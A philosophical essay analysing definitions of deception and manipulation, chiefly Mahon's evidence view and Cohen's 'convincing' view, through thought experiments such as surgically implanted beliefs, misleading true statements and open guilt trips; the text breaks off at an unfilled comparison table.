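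If Andrew faked the newspaper cutting and showed it to the drugged Ben, intending him to believe in vampires, he meets all of Mahon's conditions for deception, even though the drug was the main cause of Ben's belief. If the cutting is genuine and Ben comes across it by chance, nobody deceives him. Carla interfered with Ben's mind in both cases, which is arguably worse than what Andrew did, but she did not deceive him because she gave him no evidence.

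Surgery and evidence can also both contribute to a belief. Suppose the surgeon raises Ben's confidence from 0.01 to 0.6, and Andrew then shows him a forged cutting that reasonably leads him to double his odds. They go from 3 to 2 up to 3 to 1, so his confidence is again 0.75. His odds have grown by a factor of 297 overall, and the surgery alone multiplied them by 148.5. Mahon's definition does not clearly settle whether this is deception, because Ben's belief is based only partly on the cutting and the rest of his confidence has no basis. The definition would have to specify how much of a belief must rest on the evidence.

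A confidence of 0.75 may not amount to belief, but many philosophers would not require belief for deception. Fallis and Lewis point out that a big bet in poker may not convince your opponent that you have a strong hand, but may create enough doubt to make him fold. Fehige and Wessels count strengthening a false belief among the possible effects of deception. The evidence view can allow for both cases by requiring evidence that takes the victim further from the truth, rather than evidence that produces an outright belief.

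If there are only two possibilities, evidence that makes the false one seem more likely must make the true one seem less likely. With three, evidence can make both seem more likely. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, which a male at first considers equally likely. An amphibious female sends him a signal that rules out only that she is aquatic. His confidence in a falsehood, that she is terrestrial, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and on an influential analysis by the philosopher Brian Skyrms this is enough to make the signal misleading. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's test is too broad. Someone might object to it here because the male's confidence in the truth, that she is amphibious, has also risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

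### What counts as evidence

Mahon's definition does not require the evidence to be good, and it shouldn't. If it did, using poor evidence to mislead a gullible person would not count as deception. A man who sends his savings to a prince he knows only from a badly spelled email has poor evidence that the prince exists, but the sender has still deceived him. Wehofsits's account explicitly allows for this, since the deceiver may provide evidence that the deceiver believes to be "fake or insufficient".

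The evidence need not even support the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adapts a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, knowing that Trofim distrusts him and will conclude that he is going to Minsk. If Trofim does, Pavel has deceived him with a true statement that a more trusting listener would have believed. So deception must depend on how the victim interprets the evidence, not on what it supports.

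But the view may include too much if anything a victim takes as evidence counts. In another of Cohen's examples, a company makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that these pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, which are otherwise identical. Cohen denies that this is deception, because pills have to be some colour and no colour is more truthful than another. The evidence view can agree about customers whom the colour affects without their noticing. But a customer who thinks "the blue ones must be the strong ones" has treated the colour as evidence. On this view, the company seems to have deceived her but not the customers who didn't notice the colour's effect, even though they all hold the same false belief.

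A defender could accept this, since the same trick often fools one person and not another. I think it would be better to require that the deceiver intend the victim to treat the thing as evidence. Pavel intends Trofim to reason from his remark, whereas the company is relying on an association and doesn't need anyone to think about the colour.

The evidence view does better with silence. On Carson's account, whether silence deceives can depend on a professional duty, and it was not obvious what a duty has to do with causing beliefs. On the evidence view, the duty matters because it makes the silence informative. Suppose an auditor who found mismanagement would report it 95% of the time. Her silence is then 20 times likelier if the accounts are clean than if they are not, and shareholders who rely on it are reasoning well. A neighbour who happened to know about the mismanagement might have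 mentioned it only 10% of the time. His silence is only about 1.1 times likelier if the accounts are clean, which is too weak a reason to base a belief on. The law sometimes treats silence in a similar way. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 Californian case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a prospective juror did not speak or raise his hand in response to questions. His silence counted as a negative answer, and it made him guilty of perjury.

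The hardest question about evidence for this view is whether it includes Ben's own state of mind after the operation. It may seem obvious to him that there are vampires in England. If that feeling is evidence, Andrew gave Ben evidence, and the view can no longer explain why the operation is not deception. Its defenders have to say that the feeling is only part of what it is like to be sure of something, and that Ben does not base his belief on it. This is plausible for a bare feeling of certainty but less so for an apparent memory of a pale figure in a churchyard, because Ben could reason from the memory much as he would from a photograph.

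## The view that deceiving is convincing someone of a falsehood

On the evidence view, brain surgery isn't deception because the surgeon gives the patient nothing to base a belief on. Cohen also excludes brain surgery, but his reasoning leads him to exclude much more. He compares two descriptions of deception that sound alike: intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood. Most philosophers define deception as causing a false belief. Cohen thinks they should define it as convincing someone of a falsehood, because people can cause false beliefs in many ways without convincing anybody of anything.

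He argues that any correct definition of deception must require the false belief to result directly from the victim's being convinced of a falsehood that the deceiver communicated, though he doesn't offer a complete definition. He reaches this requirement by starting with the idea of intentionally causing a false belief and adding restrictions one at a time. He supports each restriction with a case that meets all the earlier conditions but, in his view, isn't deception.

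### Why engaging someone's judgement is not enough

Cohen's first restriction is that a deceiver must engage the victim's judgement through some kind of communication, which rules out Andrew's operation. But Cohen thinks it excludes only a small minority of the cases that philosophers have wrongly counted as deception.

Cohen uses the blue tranquillizers and the pine-scented house to show that more is needed. The customers use their judgement and form the false beliefs the sellers intended, yet Cohen thinks that neither seller has departed from the truth. The buyer saw the house as it is and can keep it smelling of pine, so she gets exactly what she saw and smelled. Cohen says it would have been deception if the seller had hidden a defect or answered one of her questions falsely. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives a more everyday example of colour influencing belief. Titanium dioxide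 does nothing to clean teeth, but manufacturers use it to make toothpaste white because people subconsciously expect a white paste to clean well.

One might object that the drug company deceives its customers about why it chose blue. Cohen replies that hiding your state of mind can be deceptive when that state bears on the truth of what you say, as when you state something confidently without caring whether it is true. But a colour is neither true nor false, and the company has hidden only its motive for choosing it. People have no general duty to announce their motives, a claim Cohen later defended by appeal to privacy.

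Cohen explains these cases in terms of propositions, which are things that can be true or false, such as what a sentence states. He thinks actions can communicate propositions too. People commonly take packing a suitcase to mean that someone is about to travel, and they know that others take it that way. So the man in Kant's example, who packs his bag in plain view, communicates a false proposition without speaking. Cohen also includes false implicatures, which are falsehoods a speaker conveys without stating them. When Mary tells John that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, her words are true, but a competent listener would take her to mean that she hasn't seen him. Cohen thinks this standard interpretation determines whether she communicated a falsehood.

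A blue pill has no standard interpretation of this kind. The colour makes people think of calm, but no competent shopper takes it as a statement that these pills are stronger than the orange ones. It trivially communicates that the pill is blue, but that is true and isn't what the customers are wrong about. Cohen concludes that the company's choice of colour can't be untruthful.

The pill may not be the best example, because it isn't certain that the customers are wrong. The research review Cohen cites covered how colour affects both what people expect of drugs and how well the drugs work. If blue tranquillizers calm people better because people expect them to, the customers' belief is partly true. The house example avoids this problem, since a pleasant smell doesn't raise a house's market price.

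### Misleading people with the truth

People can also cause false beliefs while communicating only truths, without even a false implicature. Cohen argues that this is never deception. He distinguishes deceivers, who corrupt the information that their target's judgement works on (its content), from manipulators, who corrupt the way that judgement works (its form). If someone communicates only truths, the content is sound, so any resulting error must lie in the form.

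Cohen supports this with three examples. In one, a doctor who wants a patient to misunderstand an operation describes it in so much detail that the patient loses track. He thinks it defies common sense to call this deception, because the doctor has said nothing false and left nothing out.

In another example, two neighbouring shops sell the same lamp for £100 in cash or £103 by card. One shop prices it at £100 and puts up a sign about a 3% surcharge for cards. The other prices it at £103 and advertises a £3 discount for cash, and its owner correctly expects most people to conclude that his shop is cheaper. Cohen points out that the owners have given equivalent information, so if one had convinced people of a falsehood, the other would have too. If 95% of customers pay by card, £103 is the more natural price to display.

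In the last example, an advertiser puts accurate information about a product in a cheerful jingle. People come to like the product because they like the tune, and this leads them to believe unfounded things about it. The evidence view matches Cohen's judgment here, since hardly anyone treats a tune as evidence about a product.

Cohen later added a case in which a speaker wants a colleague to be furious with an innocent person. The speaker reports a blunder, knowing that the colleague will immediately suspect that person, and names the real culprit only a few sentences later, when the colleague is already too angry to calm down completely. The colleague briefly believes something false, as the speaker intended. Cohen says this is normally not deception, which seems right, because the speaker didn't suggest the falsehood and soon corrected it.

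Some tricks with true information don't test the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. The wording may change their choice without giving them any false belief, in which case everyone can agree that nobody has deceived them.

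Cohen's examples are more convincing than his general argument, which assumes that a person who has only true information and reaches a false conclusion must have reasoned badly. But people can reason well from true information and still be wrong. Suppose an investment firm runs twenty funds, three of which have done well, and sends Ben accurate records of only those three. Ben, who doesn't know about the other seventeen, sensibly concludes that the firm is good at picking investments. The firm seems to have deceived him. Cohen can say that it falsely implied that the three funds were typical, and he may be right. But then the implicature has to explain why this is deception, since Ben reasoned well from accurate records. Krstić and Saville raised a related objection in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, arguing that when people are uncertain, a deceiver need not add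 any false premise to their reasoning.

### A lie that the listener does not trust

Cohen also argues that getting someone to believe a falsehood by telling it to them can fall short of deception. He describes the case abstractly, but it could go like this. Andrew tells Ben at a party that their host is a convicted arsonist. This is false, and Ben finds it absurd. But the host is within earshot, and Ben thinks Andrew is too timid to say such a thing there unless it were true. So Ben ends up believing it, as Andrew planned. According to Cohen, Andrew has not deceived Ben, because Ben didn't believe Andrew's assertion. The assertion only prompted Ben to draw a conclusion from his mistaken view of how timid Andrew was.

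Cohen therefore requires the falsehood to be the direct cause of the belief, by which he means that the listener takes the falsehood to justify the belief. He compares this to a problem about knowledge that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, you have a true belief and a good reason for it, but you don't know what time it is. Some philosophers conclude that knowledge requires the truth to be part of what justifies the belief. Cohen suggests that deception similarly requires the communicated falsehood to be the direct justification of the false belief.

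His verdict on the risky lie is hard to accept. Andrew lied to Ben to make him believe something, and Ben believes it because Andrew said it. People often believe others because lying would be risky for them. A juror may believe a witness because she would go to prison for perjury, and a customer may believe a builder because he put his promise in writing. If the witness is lying, she has surely deceived the juror, even if he thought she was dishonest but would never take that risk.

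Cohen could appeal to the distinction philosophers make between believing a person and treating what the person says as evidence. Ben draws a conclusion from the fact that Andrew said it, rather than taking Andrew's word for it. This is a real difference, but it is not obvious why only people who trust the speaker can be deceived.

The case also fits badly with Cohen's contrast between content and form. Timid people rarely take such risks, so Ben reasoned sensibly from what he knew. His mistake came from a false impression of Andrew's character, which seems to be a fault in the content, and by that test Andrew deceived him.

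### Falsehoods told for the sake of accuracy

Even convincing someone of a falsehood is not always deception, according to Cohen. A man might survive a series of events so improbable that no reasonable person would believe an exact account. If he tells the story exactly as it happened, his listeners will think he invented all of it. So he changes a few details, and they end up with false beliefs about the details but a true belief about what happened overall. Cohen holds that this isn't deception if the man knows the exact account would have misled them about the whole, and has good reason to think they care about the whole and not the details.

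Cohen's real-life example is an Assistant Secretary in the British War Cabinet during the Second World War, who had to turn incoherent discussions into orderly minutes. One general often said "China" when he meant Russia, and the secretary recorded what he thought people had meant. This is a weaker example than the survivor's story, because people who read minutes don't expect a transcript and so probably don't acquire false beliefs about the exact words spoken.

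The survivor's listeners do acquire false beliefs, and it seems natural to say that he deceived them about the details for a good reason. Cohen answers that a speaker who intends to mislead people as little as possible cannot be deceiving them. He accepts that this makes the concept of deception partly ethical, because a speaker has to be sensitive to what the listeners want from the conversation. If one of the listeners were an insurance assessor who needed the details, the same story would deceive her.

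### True statements and double bluffs

Cohen's view handles many true but misleading statements well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deception mentions Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which he meant people to take as a denial that there had ever been one. If listeners would normally take it that way, Clinton communicated a falsehood in Cohen's sense. Similarly, when a thief is asked whether he stole the money and says "Yeah, right, of course I did" in an ironic tone, a competent listener hears a denial, even though his words are true.

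It is less clear whether an academic deceives restaurant staff when she reserves a table as "Dr." in the hope that they will take her for a physician, and so for a richer customer. On Cohen's view, this depends on what competent staff would usually understand by the title. Suppose only one waiter in ten would think of a physician, but she knows that the waiter taking her booking is one who would. She seems to deceive him just as much as she would if every waiter made the same mistake.

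One of Cohen's later examples raises the same problem. Ben asks whether Nicky is at home. Andrew knows that it is Thursday and that Ben thinks it is Wednesday, and he truthfully answers that she is not home on Wednesdays. Cohen says this deceives Ben through a type of double bluff. But a listener who knew what day it was would find the answer puzzling, or take it to mean that Nicky was in. To count the answer as a false implicature, Cohen has to let the standard interpretation depend on Ben's private mistake about the day.

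Even this doesn't make Pavel a deceiver under Cohen's clause. Trofim understands the remark about Pinsk and gets the idea of Minsk from his low opinion of Pavel, not from interpreting the words, so Pavel has communicated a truth. The Stanford entry, however, says plainly that Pavel has deceived Trofim.

In a footnote, Cohen says that some double bluffs are deceptions and others are only manipulations, but he doesn't explain how to tell them apart. It is hard to see how any genuine double bluff could meet Cohen's clause. If Pavel had said the opposite of the truth so regularly that "Pinsk" had come to mean "Minsk" between him and Trofim, he would be communicating a falsehood, but in a code they both understood. Wehofsits's condition doesn't exclude Pavel, because Pavel presumably thinks his remark is insufficient evidence that he is going to Minsk.

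Cohen's position on false implicatures is less clear in his later chapter, where he lists them among manipulations that bypass or subvert the victim's reason. This doesn't contradict his earlier view that false implicatures communicate falsehoods, since he allows that an act can be both manipulation and deception. But John reasoned well when he took Mary to mean that she hadn't seen Valentino. If her answer subverted his reason, many ordinary lies subvert their victims' reason too, and the contrast between content and form no longer separates deceivers from other manipulators.

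### Deceivers who send no message

Fallis rejects Cohen's definition because it excludes clear instances of deception. For example, a burglar who leaves by the front door might first plant footprints leading to the garden wall so that the detective will search in the wrong direction. The burglar isn't telling the detective anything, and the trick works only if the detective doesn't realise that someone made the footprints for him to find. Yet if the detective falls for it, the burglar has deceived him.

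Cohen might reply that the footprints communicate a proposition in his extended sense, since people know what footprints mean. After all, the thief who watches Kant's man pack doesn't think anyone is addressing him either. But if the footprints count for this reason, communicating a proposition amounts to little more than producing something from which others will draw a conclusion. That is very close to producing evidence, so Cohen's view would become a version of the evidence view.

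To keep the views apart, Cohen could require a convention, such as the one that makes a nod mean yes. This would exclude the footprints, but it might also exclude the suitcase. People don't usually pack to tell anyone that they are leaving. An observer infers that they are leaving because people who pack usually leave, much as he infers rain from dark clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry classes the packed bag as a natural or causal sign, and contrasts it with conventional signs such as a wedding ring or a police uniform. Cohen can hardly exclude the suitcase, because he calls it a paradigm of deception without words.

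### Whether content and form come apart

Cohen defends the blue pill partly on the ground that pills must have some colour. But oranges must have some colour too, and a grocer who dyes unripe ones to make them look ripe deceives his customers. The cases differ because an orange's colour usually indicates its ripeness, and shoppers rely on this, whereas nothing in Cohen's example suggests that blue pills tend to be stronger.

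A pill's colour could come to indicate its strength. The blood thinner warfarin already comes in tablets with a different colour for each dose, and a company that sold weak tablets in the colour of strong ones would deceive patients. Cohen can accept this, because a convention gives each colour a meaning. But suppose tranquillizers have no such convention, and most of the strong ones happen to be blue because their makers all read the same research. A pharmacist who has noticed the pattern could reasonably assume that a new blue pill is strong. If the pill is weak and the company expected him to make this mistake, it has deceived him, even though it has stated nothing and broken no convention. The colour gave him misleading information, so the fault is in the content of his judgement.

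The pine scent can also work in either way. Suppose the house is damp, and the seller sprays the scent to cover the musty smell. Cohen says that concealing a defect would be deception. But it is unclear what falsehood the seller has communicated, since a pleasant smell doesn't normally mean "there is no damp here". Cohen could say that showing someone a house implies that you haven't hidden its defects. The explanation is simpler on the evidence view. Damp houses usually smell musty, so the buyer took the absence of that smell as evidence that the house was dry.

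A similar problem arises when a patient is given too much information. Suppose a surgeon mentions the only serious risk of an operation on page 38 of a 60-page form. One patient misses it because she is exhausted, so the length of the form has impaired her judgement. Another skims the later pages because she assumes that the hospital would put anything serious near the front. Her reasoning is sensible, but the layout has misled her about what matters. If the surgeon planned both outcomes, Cohen's contrast implies that he manipulated the first patient and deceived the second with the same form, although every sentence in it is true.

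## What manipulation is and how far it overlaps with deception

Cohen says that the makers of the blue tranquillizers manipulated their customers without deceiving them. To assess this claim, we need to know what manipulation is and whether one act can be both manipulation and deception. We also need to know this to classify what Andrew did to Ben. If Andrew did not deceive Ben, he may not have manipulated him either, because operating on an unconscious man is not much like typical manipulation, such as flattery or a guilt trip.

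Most definitions of manipulation describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each fits some examples well and others badly.

### Influence that bypasses reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates bypassing reasoning with subliminal advertising as people commonly, and probably wrongly, imagine it. You drink Coke because a message you didn't notice urged you to. That would clearly be manipulation, but none of Irving's tactics works that way. When he makes Tonya feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do. So if manipulation had to bypass reasoning completely, most of what we ordinarily call manipulation would not qualify.

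Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, illustrates this problem with an election. Jones is running for US president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and the Bible, but he regularly quotes Scripture in his speeches. The voters conclude that he is like them, and their values make that a reason to vote for him. Jones seems to have manipulated them, yet he relied on their reasoning. He would have had no reason to quote Scripture if he had thought them incapable of drawing that conclusion.

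The usual response is that manipulators bypass or subvert reason. Jones's voters reasoned, but he led them to a choice they might not have made if they had known more about him. Gorin replies that manipulators can leave their victims' reasoning intact. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then I have to leave the country for good, and I never tell the lie. If you later read about the plan in my journal, you could reasonably say that I had been manipulating you, although everything I told you was true and your reasoning was sound.

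These cases show that manipulators don't have to bypass reason. The claim that matters for Andrew is that bypassing someone's reason is enough for manipulation, and these cases don't refute it. Cohen challenges that claim with everyday examples, such as smiling at a clerk to get better service or dressing smartly for a job interview. But the clerk sees the smile and responds to it, so the smile doesn't bypass his perception and judgement the way surgery does.

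Changing someone's belief in a way that completely bypasses their reasoning does not seem to be enough for manipulation. For example, a nurse gives a drug to a feverish patient who believes that there are spiders on the wall. His fever drops and he stops believing it. The nurse has deliberately changed what he believes without involving his reasoning, but it would be odd to say that she had manipulated him.

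Some philosophers say instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which the victim does not notice and could not easily notice. This covers subliminal messages and the pine-scented house, but not a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because they know what he is doing. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, also rejects the view because people sometimes manipulate others openly.

### Trickery and pressure

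The philosopher Robert Noggle developed the best-known version of the view that manipulation is trickery. He argued in 1996 that there are norms for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulation is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". A belief violates them if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in both ways, by making him believe that his wife is unfaithful and by working him into a jealous rage. The account explains why the nurse did not manipulate her patient, since she rid him of a false belief.

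Noggle's account seems to require that manipulators aim to make people's mental states worse. Gorin objects that some manipulators believe they are improving those states. For example, a doctor might choose between saying "90% survive" and "10% die" to steer a severely depressed patient towards the decision that fits the patient's own considered judgement. The doctor is trying to help the patient decide well, but is still manipulating them.

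Michael Klenk makes a related criticism in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. The trickery account holds that manipulators try to get people to violate what the manipulators themselves think are the norms, but many manipulators have no such aim. A salesman who tells every customer that the offer ends tonight may not care whether this gives them a good reason to buy, as long as they buy. If the offer really ends tonight, he has given them a relevant fact, but only because it works. Klenk concludes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that manipulators choose a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This fits the salesman and Jones better than Gorin's doctor, who cares a good deal about the patient's reasons.

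The trickery account also has trouble explaining why nagging, peer pressure and threats to sulk are manipulative, since they don't have to trick anyone. Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He isn't convinced he needs it, and he could say no, but it would be awkward.

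This suggests a scale, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation in between. Cohen doubts that the scale works. A gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer harder to resist, but only the threat is coercion. The scale also has no place for Jones, who put no pressure on anyone.

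Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, tries to explain both trickery and pressure with a single account. On his Mistake Account, all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. People who are tricked adopt a faulty belief or emotion, while people who give in to pressure act against their better judgement, for example by buying a phone just to stop someone's nagging.

Cohen answers with an example from Anne Barnhill. You don't want to go camping, but your partner does, and calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you correctly judge that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. Your partner has manipulated you, but you have made no mistake. This seems right to me, although Noggle could reply that your partner changed your situation rather than your mind, which is a different kind of manipulation.

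Cohen thinks no definition of manipulation will succeed, because we recognise it by its resemblance to clear examples. In *Manipulation*, a 2025 book with the same title as Noggle's, Sunstein also doubts that one definition will cover everything. But we can still compare manipulation with deception if we can find clear cases of one without the other.

### Whether all manipulation is deception

Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulation always involves deception. As Cohen reconstructs the argument, manipulators always hide their true intentions, which gives their victims false beliefs about those intentions, and causing those false beliefs is deception.

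Cohen's best counterexample is an open guilt trip. A mother objects to a trivial decision by her daughter that is none of the mother's business. She reminds her daughter how hard it was to bring her up and asks how she could treat her own mother like this. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing but gives in anyway, because her mother's guilt trips tend to work on her. Even if the mother was trying to hide her intention, she failed, and a failed attempt to deceive is not deception.

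Bělohrad replies that the mother could not have succeeded if she had announced her intention. This may be true, but it isn't enough for his argument, because a person can, as the mother did, leave something unsaid without giving anyone a false belief about it.

Cohen also tries to answer this reply directly, using the example of placebos that doctors prescribe openly. The doctor explains that the pills contain no active drug, and there is growing evidence that they can still help. The example shows that an influence can work even after it has been fully explained, but I don't think it shows that manipulation can. The patient knows what the pills are and why the doctor is prescribing them, and is free to refuse. Scientists call almost any experimental intervention a manipulation, and the placebo may be a manipulation only in that sense.

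One could also defend Bělohrad's view by arguing that open manipulation is really coercion. If the daughter sees what is happening and still can't resist, perhaps her mother has forced her. Cohen replies that this would make coercion far too common. Drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there and are charmed anyway, but nobody would say the companies had coerced them into prescribing. Similarly, a man contesting his divorce settlement can't excuse his adultery by proving that someone openly seduced him.

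An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Joel Rudinow's case of a malingerer, which supports the same conclusion. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to agree. The man deceived the officer, but he manipulated the psychiatrist without giving her any false belief.

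Cohen's remaining counterexample concerns hidden intentions. A stroke has left Nicole's neighbour Isaac with a minor disability that makes him feel worthless. Nicole needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry, so she knocks on his door and says that she needs one. He offers to make it before she finishes her sentence. Isaac thinks that she came for help and doesn't realise that her aim was to help him. Cohen holds that she manipulated him but did not deceive him, because what she said was true and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives.

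This example is less convincing because it depends on the definition of deception. By Cohen's own description, Nicole intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her intention, which is enough for deception on the traditional definition. Her request was also evidence for the false belief, so the evidence view seems to give the same answer. Even on Cohen's convincing view, asking a carpenter about a shelf arguably implies that you came mainly for the shelf. Cohen is right that a society in which people always announced their kind motives would be worse, but that may only show that Nicole's deception was harmless, like Jacobo's compliment about the dress.

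Bělohrad's view fails even without Nicole. The daughter and the psychiatrist both knew what was going on, and someone manipulated each of them.

### Whether all deception is manipulation

The opposite view, that all deception is manipulation, is harder to refute. On Noggle's account, manipulation is getting people's mental states to fall short of the norms for those states. Intentionally giving someone a false belief is a standard example of this, so deception is a special case of manipulation on his account.

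Krstić and Saville also hold this view in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, because they think deceiving someone who is uncertain must involve manipulating that person's response. On their account, such manipulation is deceptive because it is covert. They count open guilt trips as manipulation but not deception.

Covertness alone is not enough for deception, however. If a shopkeeper secretly chooses slow music to make customers linger, and it works without giving them any false belief, he has not deceived them. So the manipulation would also have to cause a false belief. If we add that requirement, the makers of the blue pills do deceive their customers, contrary to what Cohen says.

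Cohen offers several cases of deception without manipulation. One depends on the view that people can deceive unintentionally. If Mele deceived his son about the keys, he did it without manipulating him, since manipulation has to be intentional. But most philosophers would say that Mele only misled his son.

Another case is Larry, a compulsive storyteller who answers people's questions with beautiful, believable falsehoods because he enjoys inventing them, and who doesn't care what effect they have. Cohen says Larry deceives his listeners, because he knowingly tells them falsehoods when they expect the truth, but doesn't manipulate them, because he isn't trying to influence them.

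I don't think this case works. If Larry doesn't intend to make anyone believe his stories, he doesn't meet the traditional definition or Mahon's, which both require him to cause the false belief intentionally. He doesn't fit Cohen's convincing view either, because he isn't trying to convince anybody. If we say instead that he intends the false beliefs because he knows his listeners will form them, then he also intends to influence them, and we lose the reason for denying that he manipulates them.

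The best candidate for deception without manipulation involves a man called Smith, who has woken up in a bad mood. A passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but wants to avoid a conversation, so he says "No clue!" The passer-by believes him and walks on. This is deception on all the accounts considered so far, because Smith told a lie and the passer-by believed it. But Smith doesn't seem to have manipulated him.

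Cohen explains this by pointing out that we commonly describe manipulators as pushing people's buttons or pulling their strings. Manipulators have to pay some attention to the other person, understand what moves them, and use that understanding to give them a part in a plan. Smith, who wants the passer-by to go away, does none of this, and his lie misleads simply because of what the words mean. Cohen says the lie does not "operate the passerby from within", and compares it to turning someone's head by force so that they can't see.

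A defender of Noggle could say that "manipulated" sounds wrong only because it is too grand a word for such a petty lie. But suppose the passer-by is carrying an injured child and asks the way to the hospital, and Smith still says "No clue!" to get rid of him. His lie is appalling, but "manipulated" sounds no better than before. This suggests that the word sounds wrong because the lie involves too little attention to the other person, not because it is too minor.

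If we go by ordinary usage, Cohen seems right that manipulation and deception overlap and neither contains the other. The argument isn't a proof, and Cohen doesn't claim it is. Someone who finds Noggle's definition useful can accept that Smith manipulated the passer-by, just as a defender of the traditional definition can accept that Andrew deceived Ben.

Many acts are both manipulative and deceptive. When John asked Mary whether she had seen Valentino, she misled him with a true remark about mononucleosis, and to do so she had to predict what he would infer from it. Cohen suggests that people who mislead by implication are usually more manipulative than plain liars because they have to steer the victim's interpretation, whereas liars can simply say what they want the victim to believe.

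### Where the operation falls

All these examples concern what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls ordinary manipulation. Andrew's operation uses the same method as the global manipulation imagined in debates on free will, but it changes only one belief, so neither label obviously fits.

Gorin would probably call the operation manipulation. He discusses Harry Frankfurt's example of a man called Black, who has a device that can control what goes on in Jones's brain (a different Jones) and so determine what Jones chooses. Black never needs to use the device in Frankfurt's story, but Gorin says that if he did, it would be manipulation that entirely bypassed Jones's rational capacities.

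Under the definitions of ordinary manipulation, it is unclear whether Andrew manipulated Ben. He made one of Ben's beliefs fall short of the norm for beliefs, so he meets the wording of Noggle's 1996 definition. He also induced a mistake, if a false belief counts as one. But Noggle describes the Mistake Account as a theory of ordinary manipulation, so it may not be fair to apply it to surgery. And if manipulators have to trick people, the same problem arises as with deception, because "Andrew tricked Ben into believing in vampires" sounds as wrong as "Andrew deceived Ben".

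On the pressure account, the operation clearly isn't manipulation, because Ben never had the chance to give in or resist. It isn't manipulation on Massimo Renzo's recent account either. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act for reasons to make the person respond badly to those reasons, and Andrew made no use of that capacity in Ben.

It is less clear how Cohen's idea that manipulators operate people from within applies here. A brain surgeon does this in one sense. But when we say that a mother pushes her daughter's buttons, we mean that she uses the daughter's guilt. The daughter feels it, thinks about it, and does what her mother wanted. Andrew did not use Ben's guilt, vanity or fear, and Ben did not respond to anything. Cohen says in a footnote that steering someone physically, as with a cattle prod, is clearly not manipulation in the relevant sense. The same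 seems true of changing someone's beliefs surgically.

Andrew might have needed to know a good deal about Ben. A belief in vampires may not last if the patient is sure that the dead stay dead, so a careful surgeon would find out what else the patient believed. Manipulators have that kind of insight, but Andrew would have used it to decide where to cut, not to predict how Ben would react to something.

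Cohen also distinguishes two meanings of "manipulation". An orthopaedist manipulates a fracture by handling it, while a flatterer manipulates a person by influencing their psychology. Andrew's operation has something of both, because he handled Ben's brain to change his mind. That may be why "manipulation" seems a natural word for what he did, even though the operation has little in common with flattery.

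Cohen's own theory of manipulation may point the other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that we see an influence as manipulation when it fits the metaphor of operating someone as a mechanism. The features that make the metaphor fit include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, a lack of transparency, effects that the target does not want, and departure from what we would expect in the situation. The operation has nearly all of these, and the main one it lacks is exploiting a psychological weakness. Cohen could reply that a metaphor fits only what it does not literally describe. A flatterer treats a person like a machine with levers, whereas Andrew really was adjusting a physical mechanism.

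I find that reply fairly persuasive. If it is right, and if deception has to work through evidence or communication, then direct alteration of a belief is neither deception nor manipulation in the everyday sense. We could still call it global manipulation, or a small-scale version of it, but that technical term doesn't imply that surgery resembles what Irving does to Tonya, and operating on more of Ben's beliefs would not increase the resemblance.

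"Coercion" doesn't quite fit Ben's case either. Sunstein defines it as the threatened or actual application of force, and operating on someone without consent does involve force. But he adds that coercion is usually open, and that people who face it still have alternatives, such as paying a fine. Ben had none, and may not have known that anything was happening. His case is closer to taking hold of a sleeping man's hand and making it sign a contract, which doesn't involve deceiving the man, manipulating him in the everyday sense, or threatening him.

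Surgery can still be part of ordinary manipulation. Suppose Andrew operates on Ben to make him dread the dark, but leaves his beliefs alone. Andrew knows that Ben looks for explanations of his own feelings and grew up on vampire stories, so he expects Ben to conclude that something must be out there. If Ben does, Andrew has used Ben's psychology much as Iago used Othello's, because the operation produced only the fear and Ben reached the belief through his own thinking.

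## Altered, implanted and erased memories

When Andrew operates on Ben to make him dread the dark, Ben works out an explanation himself. An operation on Ben's memory could require him to work out just as much, or nothing. "Altering someone's memory" covers several acts, and whether Andrew has deceived Ben depends on which one he performs.

Andrew might implant only the belief that there are vampires in England, as in the standard case. He might implant an apparent memory of a pale figure with fangs in a Yorkshire churchyard and leave Ben to draw the conclusion. If Ben had really seen such a figure, and later met the actor who plays a vampire there for tourists, Andrew might erase his memory of meeting the actor. Or he might leave Ben's brain alone and forge an entry in the diary Ben uses to keep track of his life. The three definitions, read literally, classify these acts as follows.

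| What Andrew does | Traditional definition | Evidence view | Convincing view |
|---|---|---|---|
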